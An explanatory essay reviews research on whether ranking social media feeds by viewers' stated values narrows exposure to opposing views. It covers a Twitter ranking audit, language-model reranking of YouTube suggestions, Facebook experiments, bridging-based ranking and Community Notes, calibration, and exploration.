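How varied someone's viewing appears also depends on the categories used to measure it. Ten crime series are varied by title but not by genre. YouTube's partisan scores would miss a viewer's switch from cookery to gardening, and TikTok's 100 groups might put a left-wing and a right-wing commentator together because both are shown talking into microphones.

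Short studies can make a temporary interest look like a lasting one, as the difference between a day and six months on TikTok shows. They can also miss lasting gaps. Luo and colleagues suspect that a platform may show a viewer too little of a category to learn that she would enjoy it. A two-month comparison would show no difference if both groups started with the same gap.

The kind of content affects how much a service can experiment. A bad film recommendation can waste a viewer's evening, whereas a short-video app can show an unfamiliar subject for a few seconds and learn from the viewer's reaction. News depends heavily on the day's events, which can push many readers towards one category at once.

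## Does ranking by viewers' own values narrow what they see?

Most evidence on this question concerns politics, where researchers can sort posts by whether they come from the viewer's own side or the opposing side. The most direct evidence comes from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, for which Milli and colleagues audited Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed, then worked out what users would have seen if Twitter had ranked posts by users' stated preferences.

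### What Twitter's ranking added

The researchers recruited 806 American users, many of whom took part more than once. A browser extension collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants read the two sets of posts mixed together in random order.

For each post, participants judged the author's emotions and reported their own. If a post was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side and how it made them feel about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

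Posts from the engagement-based ranking expressed 0.47 SD more anger than those from the chronological feed. Among political posts alone, the difference was 0.75 SD. Readers might see more anger in posts they disagree with, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the posts and got similar results.

| Share of political posts | Chronological feed | Engagement-based ranking |
|---|---|---|
| From the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
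| From the opposing side | 11% | 16% |
| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Hostile to the author's opponents | 38% | 46% |

Engagement-based ranking increased posts from the opposing side by almost half but hardly increased posts from the reader's own side, which made these feeds slightly less one-sided. After reading the posts it selected, though, people felt worse about the opposing side, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own.

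This pattern may not hold on other platforms. Guess and colleagues found in a 2023 study that Facebook's ranking increased content from both sides, with a larger increase for the user's own side.

### A feed of posts people said they wanted

To simulate a feed based on stated preferences, Milli and colleagues gave each post 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They built the feed from the ten highest-scoring posts and broke ties at random.

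They also tried a variant that took half a point off any post hostile to the author's political opponents. A hostile post that the person wanted would score 0.5, still above a harmless post that left them indifferent. The penalty therefore only affected the order of posts that the person rated equally.

The table shows how each feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Engagement-based ranking | Stated preferences | Stated preferences with the penalty |
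|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Ranking by stated preferences removed most of the anger and hostility that Twitter's ranking had added, but the feed was still slightly angrier than the chronological one. People had also felt much happier reading the posts that stated-preference ranking selected.

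But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing posts by the opposing side and attacks on the reader's own side. In the feed based on stated preferences, attacks on the reader's opponents made up 33% of political posts, compared with 34% under Twitter's ranking. Of the three feeds, it had the largest share of posts from the reader's own side and the smallest from the opposing side. Its effect on how people felt about their opponents did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's ranking.

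The variant with the penalty cut attacks on the reader's opponents to 17% of political posts and satisfied stated preferences just as well, according to the paper's supplement. Milli and colleagues also report that it avoided giving people more content from their own side. It could do this because people had only three possible answers, which left many posts tied. A platform that predicts preferences on a finer scale would have few exact ties, so a penalty large enough to matter would sometimes override what the viewer wanted.

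### What the simulation could not test

The biggest limitation is the small number of posts. Each person had typically rated about 18 different posts, since two or three of the roughly 20 usually appeared in both feeds. Any feed of ten therefore had to include more than half of them. A real platform has thousands of posts, so it could find many more from the viewer's own side, or many more polite posts from opponents.

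Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome respectful posts from the other side, but that the pool contained few of them. Twitter had selected about half the posts in the pool for engagement. A larger pool could therefore make a feed based on stated preferences either more or less one-sided than the simulated one.

The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43% in a national survey). The researchers measured each person's feeds at particular moments, so they could not see how a different ranking would change which accounts people followed.

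The answers were also about individual posts, not values. Someone who values caring may still not want to see an appeal for a children's hospital at a particular moment.

Ranking by stated preferences may narrow some parts of a feed and widen others. Agan and colleagues studied in-groups on Facebook defined by race or religion instead of party. They found that ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own group, while ranking by stated preferences reduced it. Milli and colleagues, who discuss this work in the Twitter study, suggest that people favour their own race or religion partly by reflex, but their own political side more deliberately. If so, asking people to reflect before they choose would reduce the first kind of favouritism more than the second.

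### When a language model personalises YouTube

Systems that rank by values use language models to judge each post, and these models can respond to a viewer's politics without being told to. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having three models rerank YouTube's suggestions.

The researchers used the real viewing histories of 97 Americans, divided into 9,848 overlapping sessions of ten videos. Automated accounts had replayed these histories to collect the 30 videos that YouTube suggested after each session. The models received summaries of the ten watched videos and the 30 suggestions. In one version of the instructions, the models only had to match the person's recent viewing. In another, they also had to broaden the range of topics and political views, and move conspiratorial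 or extreme videos down.

YouTube's own order showed no preference for the viewer's political side. 50% of the time, it ranked a video that shared the viewer's leaning above one that didn't. When models were told only to personalise the order, this rose to between 59% and 71%, depending on the model. The variety of political leanings in the top ten, measured by entropy, was 0.17 to 0.26 lower than YouTube's 1.51.

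Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not. In a separate test that asked the models to prioritize partisan content, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 requests.

The added constraints reversed much of the narrowing that the models had caused. The chance that a video from the viewer's side would rank above another fell by 13 to 24 percentage points compared with personalisation alone, and all three models ranked conspiratorial and extreme videos lower than YouTube had. But the top ten was no more politically varied than YouTube's, even though the instruction asked for variety.

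The constrained order also lost most of the improvement in how closely the top videos resembled what the person watched next, but it still matched viewers' interests at least as well as YouTube's order did.

Ghasemian and colleagues also used invented viewing histories to test whether the models prioritized topic or political side. For example, when a viewer had watched only far-right videos about immigration, the models tended to rank a far-left video about immigration above a far-right video about another topic. The same happened with abortion, but for elections the language models tended to put the viewer's political side first.

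When all the candidate videos were about the same topic, every model ranked those on the viewer's side higher. For the viewer with far-right views on immigration, far-right videos ranked above the others 80–89% of the time. A list can therefore stay on a person's favourite topic and still leave out the views they oppose.

These models matched viewing histories, not stated values, and no one watched the reranked lists. The main results also cover only right-leaning sessions, because the data contained few left-leaning ones. The study is still a reason to check any feed that uses a language model to match posts to a person. Posts that express someone's values may also use the language of that person's party, and a model could match on both.

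### From a viewer's values to a one-sided feed

The worry that value-aligned ranking will create echo chambers depends on four claims:

1. A value-aligned feed favours posts that express the viewer's values.
2. People's values go together with their politics.
3. The feed will therefore show fewer posts from the opposing side.
4. People who see less from the opposing side become more fixed in their views.

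There is fair evidence that feeds ranked by viewers' values do favour those values, since people in the slider experiments by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognised the feed ranked by their own values more often than chance. A system that often misjudged a viewer's values would favour them less, and so would probably narrow the feed less.

Values also correlate with politics to some extent. They help predict how people vote, and Epstein and colleagues found that the values that X amplified conflicted more with Democrats' values than with Republicans'.

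But a value is not a viewpoint, and people can defend opposite policies by appealing to the same value. Suppose a woman who supports stricter gun laws gives caring and personal security a weight of 1 each, and all other values 0. Her feed might score four invented posts like this:

| Invented post | Stricter gun laws? | Caring | Personal security | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher wants her pupils to be safe from shootings | For | 4 | 5 | 9 |
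| A father keeps a gun to protect his children | Against | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| A student calls gun owners idiots | For | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A hunter says his rifle is none of the government's business | Against | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two posts disagree about gun laws, so she still sees the opposing view, and the insult from her own side drops to the bottom. But the ranking also pushes down the hunter's argument, which appeals to independence. She would mostly hear from opponents who argue from values she shares, and might conclude that her opponents have no other reasons. In this example, ranking by values narrows the range of arguments she sees more than the range of positions.

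In the Twitter audit, about 50 of every 100 political posts in the engagement-based ranking came from the viewer's own side and 16 from the opposing side, or roughly one opposing post for every three from their own side. If a new feed kept only posts that express the viewer's values, how much it narrowed overall would depend on how often each side's posts express those values.

| Own-side posts that express the values | Opposing posts that express them | Own-side posts kept | Opposing posts kept | Own-side posts for each opposing one |
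|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 30 | 6.4 | about 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 45 | 1.6 | about 28 |

The first feed is slightly more one-sided than Twitter's, and the second is close to an echo chamber. The studies of value-aligned ranking do not report the real percentages, although researchers could calculate them by labelling the same posts for values and political side.

### Which opposing posts would disappear?

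Losing posts from the opposing side matters less if most of them are insults, and on Twitter many probably were. In the engagement-based feed, 46% of political posts were hostile to the author's opponents and 34% attacked the reader's opponents, which leaves about 12% that attacked the reader's own side. Those attacks could only come from the opposing side, whose posts made up 16% of political posts. By this estimate, about three-quarters of the opposing side's posts were attacks on the reader's side.

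That estimate relies on the readers' own judgements, and people may be quick to see hostility in what opponents write. Posts from the reader's own side were almost as hostile, since about two-thirds of them attacked the other side. A feed that removed hostile posts whichever side they attacked would become calmer but not necessarily more one-sided. But the simulated feed based on stated preferences mostly removed attacks on the reader's side and kept attacks on the other.

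Ranking by values could narrow the feed even of a viewer who values tolerance. The system gives a high score to posts that express tolerance, whoever wrote them, so turning up the tolerance slider won't necessarily show her more people she disagrees with. Her feed could fill with people from her own side praising tolerance, while an opponent's polite post about taxes gets no boost from the slider.

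Many feeds also already contain little from the opposing side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) analysed what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About one user in five got more than 75% from like-minded sources.

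Most of this content was not about politics. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw, and news also made up about 7%, though the two may overlap. A value-aligned feed might therefore considerably change which political posts a person sees without changing most of their feed. But if someone sees only a few opposing political posts a day, losing half of them could leave almost none.

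### Does seeing less from opponents harden views?

Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta to test whether like-minded content polarises people. For three months around the 2020 election, Facebook lowered the ranking of all content from like-minded sources for about half of the 23,377 users in the experiment.

| Source of content | Usual feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
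| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The change had no detectable effect on any of eight main measures of political attitudes, including dislike of the other party, extreme views and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. People saw fewer like-minded posts, but were more likely to engage with those they did see.

This is good evidence that making a feed less one-sided does little to moderate people's views over three months. A value-aligned feed might make it more one-sided, and the researchers warn that adding like-minded content could polarise people more than removing it moderates them. They chose to reduce such content rather than add it for ethical reasons. Most participants had used Facebook for years, so any effect of like-minded content on their views may have happened long before the experiment began.

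Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did make recommendations more one-sided in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran three experiments, one on gun control and two on the minimum wage. People watched an opening video, then chose up to four more, each from a list of four suggestions. Balanced lists had two suggestions that matched the political side of the previous video and two that opposed it, while slanted lists had three that matched and one that opposed.

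Averaged across the experiments, slanted lists raised the liberal share of videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives, compared with balanced lists. People in every group also chose somewhat more videos from their own side than they would have by picking at random, so both the lists and their own choices narrowed their viewing.

The slanted lists barely changed attitudes. Their only significant effects came in the second minimum-wage experiment. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates whose first video was conservative moved 0.05 to the right. The experiments could detect persuasion, because moderates given slanted lists ended up slightly more conservative if their first video was conservative than if it was liberal.

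A fourth experiment tested "rabbit holes", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. In it, 1,032 people watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The effect on people's views did not detectably differ between the two kinds of series. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, and this share did not seem to depend on whether the videos grew more extreme.

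These experiments weaken the claim that a one-sided feed quickly radicalises most people, but participants spent an average of only 23 minutes on the site. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They also mention research in which shielding people from opposing views had benefits, because those views would have provoked a backlash.

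A feed can change people's views over a longer period, as X's algorithm did in the seven-week experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. But that algorithm showed Democrats a larger share of conservative posts, so the result fits the idea that people move towards the views they see. It does not show that hearing less from opponents hardens views.

The attacks that stay in a feed may affect viewers' feelings about their opponents more than the loss of opposing posts does. A value-aligned feed that removed attacks by both sides could make people warmer towards the other party, as the calmer feed tested by Piccardi and colleagues did. A feed that kept attacks on the viewer's opponents, as the simulated Twitter feed did, could seem pleasant while still giving her reasons to dislike them.

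### A warning about value echo chambers

404 Media asked Ziv Epstein, who led the study of values on X, whether ranking by values might create more echo chambers. He described a future in which everything people see fits the values they already have, and called it "a very scary and dark reality".

He replies that choosing values makes people pause and think about what they care about, which engagement-based feeds do not encourage. He expects many people would choose to see varied content and to engage with people who disagree with them, but says he has no data to support this. He also acknowledges that the wish for variety might not be one of the 19 values on Schwartz's list.

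That last point limits his reply, because a viewer who wants a fifth of the political posts she sees to come from opponents has no slider for that, even if she has reflected carefully on what she wants.

The Twitter audit doesn't settle whether Epstein is right about what people want, because its participants answered questions about posts one at a time. A viewer could answer "indifferent" to every opposing post and still object to a feed with none. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study designed balanced feeds for invented characters, which gives Epstein's view a little support.

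How people's viewing would change over time is also unknown. None of the studies of value-aligned ranking described so far kept people on such a feed for months and measured how varied their viewing became. Milli and colleagues simulated their feed but never gave it to anyone to use.

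## How can a feed follow a viewer's values and stay varied?

A platform can keep a value-aligned feed varied by adding a second score, reserving places for certain posts or restricting the settings a viewer can choose. Milli and colleagues tested a simple version of this, a penalty for hostile posts, and Ghasemian and colleagues used another, instructions to language models. Other methods protect different kinds of variety, such as the range of political opinions or hobbies in a feed.

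### Ranking by approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours content that appeals to people who usually disagree. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes its aim as increasing understanding and trust between groups, and stresses that people can keep disagreeing. A viewer may approve of a post for being fair and still reject its conclusion.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that starts by measuring what share of each group agrees with a statement. A simple rule is then to rank items by the lowest of these shares.

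| Invented post | Approval on one side | Approval on the other | Average | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 45% |

The two posts have nearly the same average, but B's lower figure is much higher than A's. If 60% of users belonged to the side that likes A, A would have the higher total approval, 52% to 48%.

A feed could add this figure to a viewer's value score. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest using bridging to find posts that express values opposed to the viewer's but many people still appreciate. The woman who supports stricter gun laws might then see the hunter's argument about independence, if enough people on her side thought it fair, while the student's insult would stay at the bottom.

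Meta added a similar signal to its ranking of comments in 2021. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), Meta's internal experiments had found less polarizing content, fewer views of bullying comments and fewer violations of the company's rules. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranking based on predicted approval from both parties did not significantly reduce polarization by itself.

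Bridging can also promote the wrong things. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that puppy videos would win approval from everyone without improving political debate. They also note that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a minority. A complaint by members of that minority could then score badly with both sides.

### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from viewpoint

X uses bridging in Community Notes, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The Community Notes model could also score posts, although Community Notes does not order a feed.

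Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the feature's original name, predict each rating on a scale from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful):

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of this rater.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness after the model has allowed for viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side.

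The model infers raters' political positions without X having to ask, by placing people who rate the same notes alike close together. It fits numbers to the ratings, with a penalty for large ones. The penalty is five times heavier for i_n than for f_n, so the model attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where possible.

Suppose six raters of average leniency all call a note helpful. Each has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1, and μ is 0.4. The note itself must then account for the other 0.6.

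| Who rated the note | Viewpoint (f_n) | Helpfulness (i_n) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people from one side | 0.50 | 0.10 | Hidden |
| Three people from each side | 0 | 0.59 | Shown |

The original threshold for showing a note was 0.40. Both notes had unanimous approval, but only one had it from both sides.

When many people on each side have rated a note, i_n is close to the average of the two sides' ratings, minus μ. With the same μ, a note that pleased everyone on one side and 65% on the other would score about 0.43 and appear. A note that pleased 75% of each side would score 0.35 and stay hidden, although the lower-figure rule would rank it above the first. The model is therefore better at stopping one side from deciding the result just by having more raters than at rejecting notes that divide people. X has since added further checks, including a limit on f_n.

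Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method in a survey of 7,387 users. People who saw notes chosen by this type of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the previous rule, which required 84% of raters to approve, reduced agreement by 22%. Republicans found the new selection about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats found it about three points more helpful.

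*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after Twitter switched to bridging on 28 February 2022. Contributors divided less cleanly into two camps after the change, but the negative share of their interactions rose from 32% to 39%. In a sample of 160 notes, independent evaluators rated the later ones higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. The study had no control group, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as growth in the number of contributors.

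Bridging also leaves many posts without a visible note. Bertani and colleagues cite an estimate that the public can see a note on only about 13% of posts that have at least one. This is less of a problem for a feed, which can rank a post lower without hiding it.

A designer also has to decide which disagreement to bridge. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on this second scale, but 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, but a feed that bridges only left and right could likewise miss posts that bridge a different divide.

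### Limiting how far a viewer can turn a value down

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that a viewer might change how common a value is in her feed, but only within a percentile range of the whole population. Suppose a platform measures the share of posts expressing tradition in everyone's feed and finds that a tenth of users see less than 4% and a tenth see more than 25%. If the platform uses those figures as its limits, a viewer can set her own share anywhere from 4% to 25%.

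| Share of tradition posts the viewer's settings would produce | Share she gets |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 60% | 25% |

In a feed of 100 posts, a viewer who turned tradition all the way down would see four posts expressing it instead of one. The upper limit would affect a devout viewer much more, removing 35 of the 60 posts she asked for.

The researchers proposed this but did not test it. Its effects would depend on which feeds the platform measured to set the limits. If it used engagement-ranked feeds on X, the limits would reflect X's existing promotion of tradition. If it recalculated the limits after most viewers had used their sliders to turn tradition down, the lower limit for tradition would fall.

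A minimum for a value also does not guarantee a range of opinions. The four posts about tradition could all be family recipes or all come from the viewer's own political side.

### Matching the mix to the viewer's interests

Calibration makes the mix of recommendations match the mix of a person's interests. Steck (2018) of Netflix proposed it in *Calibrated Recommendations* because a recommender optimized only for accuracy can show too much of a person's main interest and too little of the others.

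If a service's only data on a viewer is that she watches 60% documentaries and 40% comedies, its most accurate list of recommendations contains only documentaries. Each recommendation then has a 60% chance of matching the genre she picks next, compared with 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) if the service chooses genres at random in her proportions.

Information about individual films weakens this effect but does not remove it. Steck found in MovieLens ratings that the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. If a viewer is interested in two genres, the larger interest can therefore still fill a list of ten when it is more than 2.1 times the other, or above about 68% of the total. With 60% documentaries and 40% comedies, at least one comedy would get in, but documentaries would probably take more than their six places.

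Steck's remedy is to score the list as a whole:

list score = (1 − λ) × total predicted score − λ × mismatch

mismatch = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a genre's share of the viewer's history, q is its share of the list, and λ is the weight given to calibration. Steck adds a little of p to q so that the formula never divides by zero. The table uses a λ of 0.9 and assumes a predicted score of 0.60 for each documentary and 0.55 for each comedy.

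| Documentaries and comedies | Total predicted score | Mismatch | List score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 6.0 | 1.54 | −0.78 |
| 8 and 2 | 5.9 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 6 and 4 | 5.8 | 0 | 0.58 |

The penalty for leaving out comedy altogether is so large that slightly higher predicted scores cannot make up for it. In practice, the system builds the list one film at a time, each time adding the film that gives the list the best score.

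A calibrated list may be more useful even to a viewer who wants only one film. Suppose she wants a documentary on 60% of evenings and a comedy on the others, and has a 50% chance of liking each film of the right type. Ten documentaries give her a 60% chance of finding something to watch, while six documentaries and four comedies give her a 97% chance. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) shows more generally that the best list for a person who can watch only one item may be naturally calibrated.

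Calibration adds no new genres to a viewer's list, because a genre she hasn't watched gets no share of it. It may not even preserve the original mix, because the share of documentaries still gradually grows if the service keeps matching her most recent viewing. Matching a longer history, or interests she has declared, would prevent some of this.

Instagram has tested a related method for declared interests. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that prioritizes a viewer's newest interests, then those it has shown her least recently. The share of interests for which people watched a matching video for at least three seconds rose by 8.34%.

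Steck also suggests blending the viewer's history with a small share for every genre. If a service has ten genres and splits 10% of the weight equally among them, the viewer's target becomes 55% documentaries, 37% comedies and 1% for each of the other eight. The same formula could calibrate a feed to several values, so that a viewer's favourite value does not push out the others.

### Showing things outside a viewer's history

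Exploration means showing a viewer some items whose appeal to her is uncertain and learning from her response. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it on one of the largest short-video platforms. Their ranking system draws each video's score at random from the range of plausible values instead of using the single best estimate.

Suppose the system predicts that a viewer has a 50% chance of finishing a nature video, give or take 2 points, and a 40% chance of finishing a pottery video, give or take 15, because it has little evidence about pottery. Ordinary ranking always puts the nature video first. If the system instead ranks the videos by a random draw from each estimate's range, the pottery video comes first about one time in four. As evidence accumulates, the uncertainty shrinks, and the pottery video's ranking depends more on how likely she is to finish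 it.

In a six-week test, people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also rose, although the platform judged satisfaction by predicting survey answers.

The researchers also tested whether exploration improves the supply of videos. An ordinary experiment cannot show this, because a video that becomes popular in one group spreads to the other. They therefore gave each group of users its own random portion of the catalogue, and reserved places for new and little-seen videos in one group's feeds. After three months, that group's portion had 48% more videos with at least 10,000 positive responses.

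In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. The researchers infer that exploration helps viewers in the long run by enlarging the supply of good videos. This is plausible, but no single experiment tested every step from exploration to viewer satisfaction, and hiding videos at random also removes established favourites.

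Shorter tests suggest that exploration need not reduce engagement much. *PIE* (2023) reports no significant change in viewing or retention after four weeks of exploration on Facebook Watch. In *NEXT* (2026), a new source of less obvious recommendations raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of different videos shown by 0.51%. The two figures are almost equal, so people may have watched more videos without getting a wider mix. In the small *WatchLens* experiment, by contrast, lists from a single category held people longer on all four measures, with the largest difference in total watch time.

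Exploratory videos also reach viewers only if the ranking model selects them. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a test in which a language model suggested new interests for viewers. The platform showed videos from these suggestions 41% less often than videos matching known interests, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. The ranking model may undervalue unfamiliar videos, or it may have selected only the most appealing ones, which would also explain the higher watch rate.

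Proactive recommendation goes further by leading a viewer towards a chosen interest in small steps. In *ProRec-Video*, Chen, Peng and colleagues use a language model to plan the steps, for example from nutrition tips to healthy recipes. The steps are smaller for people whose recent viewing has been less varied. The researchers report that 85% of transitions succeeded, but language models simulated the viewers, so the figure is weak evidence about real people.

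A new interest may also benefit the platform more than the viewer. Luo and colleagues describe the celebrity sleep campaign, which led viewers to stay up later, as "forced exploration". Longer studies could show whether people are glad they acquired new interests, but *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) says that little or no published research tracks users' experience of recommenders over time.

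### Letting viewers ask for variety

A viewer could have a slider for variety, or ask for a fifth of her political posts to come from opponents. The system would then have to score the feed as a whole, because whether an opponent's post adds variety depends on the other posts in the feed.

Suppose the ten posts that best match a viewer's values all come from her own side and score 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 7, for a total of 77. The best two posts from opponents score 6 and 5. Replacing two of the 7s with these posts meets her target and lowers the total to 74, a loss of about 4%.

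A target for the whole feed would work better than a fixed bonus for every opposing post, because the target stops at two opposing posts. The bonus would have to exceed 2 points to bring in both posts. On a day when opponents wrote twenty posts scoring 6, the same bonus would put all of them above her side's 7s, and eight of her ten posts would come from opponents.

She would still need to say what kind of variety she wants, because two posts from opponents would satisfy her request even if both were about the same scandal.

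### Is adding variety paternalistic?

If a viewer has thought about her values and asked for a certain feed, a platform that adds other posts seems to claim that it knows better. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge the concern that bridging tries to influence people and may not respect their agency. They reply that a similar argument might apply to any system that directs attention. This shows that a platform cannot avoid influencing its viewers, but it does not justify every kind of influence.

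The objection is weak when the viewer chose the variety, and not much stronger when variety is a default she can switch off. Someone who has never seen astronomy videos cannot ask for more of them. A few trial videos give her that choice, and she loses a few seconds if she dislikes them.

A limit that viewers cannot switch off is harder to defend than one they can. A man who has given up gambling might turn wealth down to zero and still receive poker videos, because the platform requires a minimum for that value or because its exploration system is testing whether his interests have changed. A gay teenager who turns tradition down may be trying to avoid posts that condemn him. A minimum share for a value therefore needs exceptions for subjects and accounts that the viewer has explicitly excluded.

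Justifying compulsory limits requires benefits to other people, such as fellow citizens affected by the viewer's opinion of them. Those benefits would need to be larger than any that experiments have found so far, since even feeds designed to reduce polarization had small effects.

### Can opposing posts backfire?

Showing people more from the other side could also make them more hostile to it. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a 2018 paper in which Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the opposing side. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats did not change significantly. Ovadya and Thorburn therefore doubt that simply exposing people to diverse sources builds trust.

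Later experiments suggest that showing people opposing views does not usually backfire. When Nyhan and colleagues increased the share of opposing content in people's Facebook feeds, attitudes did not detectably harden. Gauthier and colleagues switched people to X's algorithm, which showed Democrats a larger share of conservative posts, but people did not dislike the other side significantly more afterward. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding news from across the political spectrum slightly reduced polarization.

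These studies differ in what people saw. Bail's account reposted politicians and other prominent partisans, while the Challenge added stories from reliable news outlets. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, the political posts that Twitter's ranking selected, many of them angry, made people feel worse about their opponents. The tone and source of opposing posts may therefore matter more than their number, though no experiment has varied tone and source along with number. If so, a feed that reserves two places for opponents should fill them with posts that some people on the viewer's side respect, the kind of post that bridging identifies.

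### Who would set the limits?

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that bridging can select corrections to misinformation without a platform or government openly choosing them, because the rule is neutral about content and viewpoint. But people at Twitter chose the threshold of 0.40, the single scale of viewpoints and the test for whose ratings count. In the original version, a person's ratings counted only if at least 66% of their early ratings matched the eventual verdict on the notes. This kept out careless raters, but may also have excluded people with unusual views.

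Groups can also exploit ranking rules. If a feed ranked posts by the lower of two sides' approval figures, either side could push any post down the feed by agreeing to reject it. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a simulation in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appear.

Limits on values would give whoever sets them even more influence. A government that controlled the minimum for obedience to rules could raise it before an election. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that platforms or governments could use value-based ranking to force values on people. They propose setting the limits by "social choice or other democratic methods", but don't specify a method.

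A randomly selected panel of users could decide how much of a feed to reserve for unfamiliar material and which exclusions a viewer can always make. Each viewer would then choose her own settings within those limits. Ovadya and Thorburn describe how randomly selected panels, with trained facilitators, have worked on abortion law in Ireland and climate policy in France. A platform with users in many countries would first have to settle whether one panel could speak for all of them.

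A company would also need a reason to accept the panel's decision. Ovadya and Thorburn expect large platforms to adopt bridging only if it is profitable, costs them nothing, or comes in response to sustained outside pressure. They also think bridging would be hardest to maintain where platforms compete for attention, since viewers who dislike the limits could move to a rival that has none.
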